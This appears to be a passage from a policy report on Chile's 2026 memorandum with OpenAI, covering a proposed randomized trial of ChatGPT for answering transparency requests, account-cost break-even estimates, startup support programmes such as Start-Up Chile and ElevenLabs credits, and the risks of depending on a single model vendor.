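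AI shifts some work to other people or to later. Nearly a third of users said that presentations and code reviews needed more checking with Copilot, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. If an official uses AI to turn a two-page briefing into six pages, the official saves time, but the minister has to spend longer reading it.

The rest of the time saved may be real but scattered through the day, and ten minutes between meetings is rarely enough to finish another file. Some British users spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk, which is good for them but does not reduce waiting times.

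Measures of output, such as the number of finished files, can also miss real benefits. Neurodivergent staff were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues were, and an employee with a hearing disability found meetings less tiring because the tool kept a record.

### Measuring success on one Chilean procedure

The science ministry could measure time saved, service quality and user satisfaction in its handling of document requests, which the transparency law already requires it to answer, normally within 20 working days.

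The numbers here are invented. Suppose the ministry receives 600 requests a year. An answer takes 16 working days on average, of which an official spends three hours on the request, and the rest is waiting for documents, a legal opinion and a signature. The trial could work like this:

1. For six months before anyone gets an account, the ministry records how long each answer takes, how many hours officials work on it, and whether the person gets the document. This is the baseline.
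2. For the next year, a computer draws lots for each new request. Officials may use ChatGPT for half of the requests and handle the other half in the usual way.
3. At the end, someone outside the joint committee compares the two halves.

#### Time saved for the public

Suppose the average time per request falls from 16 days to 12 with ChatGPT and from 16 to 14 without it. ChatGPT then accounts for only two of the four days saved, because the other requests also got two days faster.

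The trial has to run long enough to distinguish a real gain from chance. If response times typically vary by about six days around the average, a year with 300 requests in each group gives a margin of error of about one day, so a two-day gain would be fairly clear. After two months, with 50 requests in each group, the margin would be about 2.4 days, and the same gain could be chance.

The ministry should record the hours officials spend on a letter separately from the time it spends waiting. If ChatGPT cuts the work from three hours to two but the letter still waits a week for a signature, letting more people sign would be the best way to speed up the service.

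#### Service quality

Two reviewers could score 100 answers from each group without knowing which ones involved AI. They would check whether each answer covers the whole question, includes the right documents, hides other people's personal data and gives a valid legal reason for any refusal. The ministry could also count complaints to the Transparency Council.

The reviewers should also compare refusal rates. Refusing a request is usually quicker than finding the document, so an office could look faster just by refusing more of them.

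#### User satisfaction

Everyone who made a request would get the same three questions about clarity, speed and politeness a week after the answer. People who didn't get their document will often be annoyed whatever the letter is like. Because the computer assigns the groups at random, both should contain about the same number of these people, unless ChatGPT changes the number of refusals.

One weakness of this design is that an official who gets a good letter from ChatGPT may reuse its wording for requests in the other group, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The ministry could avoid this by randomly assigning officials instead of requests, but if only five people do this work, one unusually fast colleague could determine the result. A larger agency would have enough staff to randomize by official.

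### What the accounts would cost

OpenAI's standard licence for American public bodies costs $15 per user a month, plus a charge for usage. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, the company has waived the licence fee and halved the usage charge. There is no Chilean price yet. In 2023 Chile's finance ministry set a maximum of $1,250 for four ChatGPT Plus accounts for a year, or about $26 per account a month, according to The Rio Times' *Chile*.

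#### Five officials

If five officials answer the 600 requests and each account costs $30 a month including usage, the accounts would cost $1,800 a year. That equals 120 hours of work if an hour of an official's time costs the state $15. The ministry would break even if ChatGPT saved 12 minutes of the three hours each request takes. If each official also spent eight hours in training, breaking even in the first year would require saving 16 minutes per request.

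That threshold is low for a task that is mostly reading and writing. Designing and evaluating the trial would cost more than the accounts, so the ministry should choose a procedure whose results other public bodies can use.

#### A thousand officials

A thousand people are probably more than the science ministry employs, so this example assumes that other public bodies have joined. The assumptions are:

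- **Licence:** $15 per user a month, or $180,000 a year.
- **Usage:** another $15 per user a month, or $180,000. This is a guess, and heavy users could cost far more.
- **Training:** eight hours per person in the first year, worth $120,000 of working time. OpenAI provides the course free.
- **Support:** $60,000 a year for technical help and for checking a sample of the results.
- **Pay:** $15 an hour including the employer's costs, or 25 cents a minute. At 1,000 pesos to the dollar, this is about 2.2 million pesos a month. It is an assumption, not an official average.
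- **Working year:** 220 days of eight hours.
- **Use:** everyone uses the account, and the minutes are what remains after checking the AI's work.

The first-year total is $540,000. One useful minute per person per day is worth $55,000 a year (1,000 × 220 × $0.25), so breaking even takes about 9.8 useful minutes per person per day.

| Useful minutes saved per person per day | Value of the time | Gain or loss in the first year |
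|---|---|---|
| 5 | $275,000 | –$265,000 |
| 9.8 | about $540,000 | 0 |
| 19 | $1,045,000 | +$505,000 |
| 26 | $1,430,000 | +$890,000 |

If the British estimate of 26 minutes saved is right, the accounts pay off even when more than 60% of that time leads to nothing useful. If the average is closer to nine minutes, they make a small loss.

The break-even point depends most on the usage charge. If officials run coding agents or feed in long documents, and the charge rises to $60 per person a month, the break-even point would double to almost 20 minutes. It would fall to about five minutes on the terms that OpenAI gives American governments, so Chile should ask for the same terms. Lower pay raises the break-even point because the time saved is worth less. At $10 an hour, it would be about 14 minutes.

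Unused accounts are also expensive. If only half the officials used their accounts, and the usage charge also halved, each active user would have to save about 16 minutes. The ministry could avoid much of this expense by cancelling accounts that nobody has opened for two months, if the contract allows it.

OpenAI would receive $360,000 a year, while the state would mostly gain staff time and go on paying the same salaries. The state would save money only if public bodies left some posts unfilled when people retired. Otherwise the benefit would have to be faster or better answers to the public.

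## Help for Chilean startups

OpenAI could help Chilean startups whether or not public offices use ChatGPT. According to CNN Chile, the memorandum mentions access to OpenAI's technology, advice, mentoring and introductions to public bodies.

The ministry and OpenAI still have to decide which firms qualify, how many can take part and who chooses them. They also have to decide whether OpenAI will hand out credits (prepaid use of its models), how much these would be worth and when they would expire.

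### What OpenAI offers startups elsewhere

In August 2026 OpenAI and Thailand's ministry of higher education and science launched an accelerator, a short programme that helps young companies grow. OpenAI's *Supporting Thailand’s next generation of AI startups* (2026) gives details that are not available for Chile. Ten health and education startups take part for eight weeks. Each sets itself a milestone and gets $2,000 in credits, a dedicated mentor and access to the latest models. Weekly sessions cover subjects such as testing, privacy, costs and fundraising.

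One of the ten, CARIVA, is building a voice assistant for hospital phone lines. It wants the first part working on a pilot hospital's calls by the end of the programme, and OpenAI is helping it test whether the assistant recognises callers who may be describing an emergency. The programme was due to end in November with presentations to investors, hospitals and public agencies. No results seem to be public yet.

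The credits are enough to build a prototype but not to run a business. If one request to a model costs two cents, $2,000 in credits pays for 100,000 requests. An app with 1,000 users who each make ten requests a day would use them up in ten days.

Elsewhere, startups usually reach OpenAI through the venture capital firms that invest in them. OpenAI offers credits and dedicated support through "eligible VC partners". In Australia, it works with six such firms and also offers help from its engineers, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI launches startup program with six VCs*. A Chilean founder without such an investor would struggle to get this support. The agreement would be most useful if it opened the same offer to startups that the ministry or a university recommended.

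OpenAI could also include other programmes it runs. One is Grove, for people just starting a company. It begins with five weeks of workshops and mentoring at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where participants try unreleased tools (Dataconomy, 2025). Few Chilean founders could easily spend five weeks there. In Ireland, OpenAI offers small and medium-sized firms workshops, mentoring and free online courses, which would suit the small firms that Lincolao mentioned after the signing.

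### Startups and capital in Chile

The science ministry signed the agreement, but most public support for Chilean startups comes from Corfo, the state development agency. Corfo runs Start-Up Chile, a public accelerator that has attracted founders from around the world since 2010. According to Start-Up Chile's *BIG 12* (2026), the accelerator chose 59 firms from 10 countries in July 2026, out of more than 1,296 applicants. Entnerd's *Meet the 62 startups selected for BIG 10 by Start-Up Chile* reported that grants in an earlier round ranged from 15 million to 75 million pesos (about $15,000 to $75,000), depending on the programme.

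Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of Chile's AI startups. More than half of the 64 firms in the round before the latest one used AI, according to Entnerd's *Chile, LATAM, United Kingdom, Spain, Germany, Ecuador and Brazil*, but about a third of those firms were foreign, and "using AI" is a broad category. El Mercurio (2025) reported that Chile's national AI prize drew 162 valid entries in 2025, but that figure includes large companies, universities and public bodies.

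Tekios' *Start-Up Chile corona a Soyio y premia a 7 startups* (2026) describes seven startups that won prizes from Start-Up Chile in September and use AI in mining, health and retail. The overall winner was Soyio, which helps companies comply with the new data protection law. Two months later Congress postponed that law, which presumably made Soyio's product less urgent for some customers.

Chilean startups find it harder to raise money once they need to grow. Between 1998 and 2024, Corfo financed 72 venture capital funds, supporting investments of $1.061 billion in 497 companies, or about $2.1 million each, according to Entnerd's *Chile startups*. But the government considers early funding well established and sees the next stage as the bottleneck. Tekios' *Gobierno chileno ingresa proyecto de fondo de fondos para que Corfo invierta* (2026) reports that many startups look for capital abroad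 and move their parent company there, taking jobs, intellectual property and taxes with them.

Tekios also contrasts Chile's current 5.8% share of the region's investment with its first place in a regional ranking of venture capital conditions from 2006 to 2018. This exaggerates the decline, because the ranking measured conditions for investment rather than the amount invested. A 5.8% share is about what one would expect, since Chile produces roughly 5% of Latin America's economic output.

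At the end of October the government sent Congress a bill that would let Corfo invest up to $25 million in venture capital funds in the first year. Corfo would be a minority investor and would not choose the startups. The government would have nine months after the law passed to write the regulations, so little of this money is likely to reach a startup before late 2027.

Credits and mentoring mostly help early-stage firms, which already get the most support in Chile. An introduction to a hospital or ministry could do more for a growing firm, because a startup with a paying public customer can convince investors more easily. A small local firm could make its first sale through the state's quick procedure for small purchases.

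### The agreement with ElevenLabs

Olmos (2026), in *Ministerio de Ciencia y Tecnología firma acuerdo*, reported that the ministry signed an agreement with the voice company ElevenLabs in New York on 11 November, five days before Lincolao met Altman. ElevenLabs held a summit in the city that day.

It is more specific than the agreement with OpenAI:

| | ElevenLabs in Chile | OpenAI in Thailand | OpenAI for Chile |
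|---|---|---|---|
| Startups | 185, according to Lincolao | 10 | Undecided |
| Credits | Up to 44 million platform credits | $2,000 per firm | Undecided |
| Advice | Technical support | Dedicated mentor and weekly sessions | Possible guidance and mentoring |
| Length | 12 months | 8 weeks | Undecided |

Lincolao gave 185 as the number of firms that are supposed to get access in her letter to El Mercurio, CNN Chile reported. There are no figures yet for how many have used it, and it is not clear how the ministry arrived at 185.

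It is also unclear whether the limit of 44 million credits applies to each firm or to all of them together. One credit has usually covered about one character of text turned into speech, and a minute of speech takes roughly 1,000 characters. If 185 firms shared the credits, each would get about 238,000, enough for about four hours of speech for the whole year. If each firm could use 44 million, it would get more than 700 hours.

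The larger figure is more plausible, because ElevenLabs' general grant for startups in 2025 was about 33 million characters per firm over 12 months. If it is correct, the Chilean firms are getting about a third more than they could have applied for on their own. That still helps a startup building a telephone assistant, but most software companies don't need artificial voices.

ElevenLabs also has commercial reasons to be generous. Silva (2026) reports in *Mati Staniszewski, CEO de ElevenLabs* that Staniszewski, the company's chief executive, visited Chile in September and met the government. The company already had the airline JetSMART and the telephone company Claro as customers there and was hiring a local team.

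Poland, where Staniszewski comes from, bought $11 million of ElevenLabs shares in June through its state fund Vinci, as Dina (2026) reported in *Poland takes an $11M stake in ElevenLabs*. The company is worth about $11 billion, so Poland owns only about 0.1% of it, but it will gain if the value rises. Chile, by contrast, put in no money and will benefit only if its startups do something useful with the credits.

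### What helped the firms in Start-Up Chile

The best evidence on whether such support works comes from Chile. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studied the early years of Start-Up Chile.

At that time each round brought about 100 startups to Chile for six months. Every firm got a place in a shared office and roughly $40,000 without giving up any shares. Half the money came at the start and the rest three months later if the firm was still operating. About 20 firms also won a place in what the researchers call the entrepreneurship school. Their founders had half-hour monthly meetings with programme staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. They also represented the programme at public events and met prominent guests such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

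#### How the study worked

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above and just below a cutoff. Comparing all the firms that got in with all those that did not would have proved little, because the judges had picked the ones they thought best.

Judges scored the applications, and each round had a fixed number of places. In a round with 100 places, the firms ranked 100th and 101st were probably about equally good, but only the 100th was within the limit. If firms just above the cutoff later did much better than those just below it, the programme was the likely reason. This comparison is valid only if nobody could arrange for particular firms to land just above the cutoff, and the researchers present evidence that nobody did.

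The design was "fuzzy", meaning that a score above the line made participation more likely but did not settle it. The calculation corrects for this:

effect of the programme = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in participation at the line

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of firms just above the line took part and 10% of those just below did, and that 32% of all firms just above the line and 20% of all those just below later raised money. The gap is 60 percentage points in participation and 12 in fundraising, so taking part increased the chance of raising money by 20 points (12 ÷ 0.6).

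The researchers did this for admission to Start-Up Chile and again for the school, which chose its firms through a pitch competition with an informal cutoff. They had data on 3,258 applicants, 616 of whom took part, from seven rounds that began between June 2011 and June 2013. The school started in the fourth round, so the comparison for it covers only 276 competitors, 59 of whom got in. To find out what became of the firms, they searched the web for all the applicants and ran two surveys.

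#### What it found

Over the first 4.75 years, the school, money and office space together raised a firm's chance of getting further funding by 21%. They also tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the average number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8.

The researchers found no evidence that the money and office space alone affected fundraising, size or survival, though they could have missed a small effect. The result applies mainly to firms near the cutoff, and a stronger firm might have made better use of $40,000.

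#### What this suggests for OpenAI's help

Start-Up Chile's grant was 20 times the value of the credits in Thailand, and founders could spend it on far more than AI. If that much money made no measurable difference by itself, a small package of credits without mentoring probably will not either. The ministry should put most of its effort into recruiting good mentors who meet founders regularly and check their progress since the last meeting.

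The study gives weaker support for mentoring from OpenAI in particular. Every firm in the school also had the $40,000, so the results cannot show what mentoring does for a firm without that money. The school also combined several services, which Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2015) called "mentoring" in *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance*, an earlier version of the study. They speculated that contacts and accountability explained the gains. But Start-Up Chile also publicised the chosen firms, and investors may have responded to their selection. OpenAI's name could have a similar effect even if its advice were poor.

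The school's experts generally came from Chile and worked in the founder's industry. OpenAI's engineers know how to make a model more reliable, but they may not know how a Chilean mine buys software.

Only 59 firms were in the school, so a few big successes could account for much of the average gain. The researchers tested for this and found no sign that it drove their results, though they say they cannot fully rule out such problems. The firms also predate modern AI. A coding agent can now do some of the work of a programmer a startup could not afford, so credits might achieve more today than the same amount of cash did in 2012.

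Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research, and Corfo helped pay for the study, so the good results for the school should be treated with some caution. The finding that the help most participants received had no detectable effect is more credible, because neither Leatherbee nor Corfo had an obvious interest in showing it.

The simplest way to use these findings would be to offer OpenAI's help through Start-Up Chile, which already funds startups and reviews about 1,300 applications a round. Researchers could then use the application scores to repeat the study. Corfo has not joined OpenAI for Chile, so the ministry would have to persuade it first.

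### Building on one company's models

Cheap access to a leading model is a real advantage for a startup with two founders and little money. The founders can test in a week an idea that would once have needed a team of specialists. Few startups should turn down free credits for fear of depending on OpenAI later, since most will fail before that matters, usually because too few people want the product.

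The more immediate danger is that the credits hide a product's true cost. Suppose a startup charges clinics $300 a month for an assistant that books appointments. Each month, a clinic uses $250 worth of OpenAI's models and costs another $100 to support. The startup seems to earn $200 per clinic while the credits last, but loses $50 per clinic once they run out. With four clinics, $2,000 in credits would last two months, and the founders would then have to raise a price their customers had only just accepted. Founders should include the full cost of the models in their prices from the start.

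OpenAI could also become a competitor. Founders in its programmes give feedback that "directly informs" its product plans, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI Boosts AI Adoption With Mexican Startup Partnerships*. The feedback helps OpenAI fix problems for its customers, but it also shows the company which uses are worth building into ChatGPT. A startup that only adds a Spanish-language menu to OpenAI's model is very exposed to this competition. It would be much safer if it had connected its assistant to the booking systems of 50 Chilean clinics, because OpenAI is unlikely to do that work itself.

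A young firm can usually change models more easily than a government office, since it has less old software and fewer staff to retrain. It can also use several models at once. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system, previewed by ElevenLabs, that sends the simple parts of a conversation to a cheap model and the harder parts to a frontier model. A Chilean startup could similarly divide work between models from two companies.

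The state has its own reason to encourage this. If a hospital buys an assistant from a Chilean startup that uses only OpenAI's models, it depends on OpenAI too, even though its contract is with a local firm. The ministry should therefore also introduce public bodies to startups that use other companies' models or Latam-GPT.
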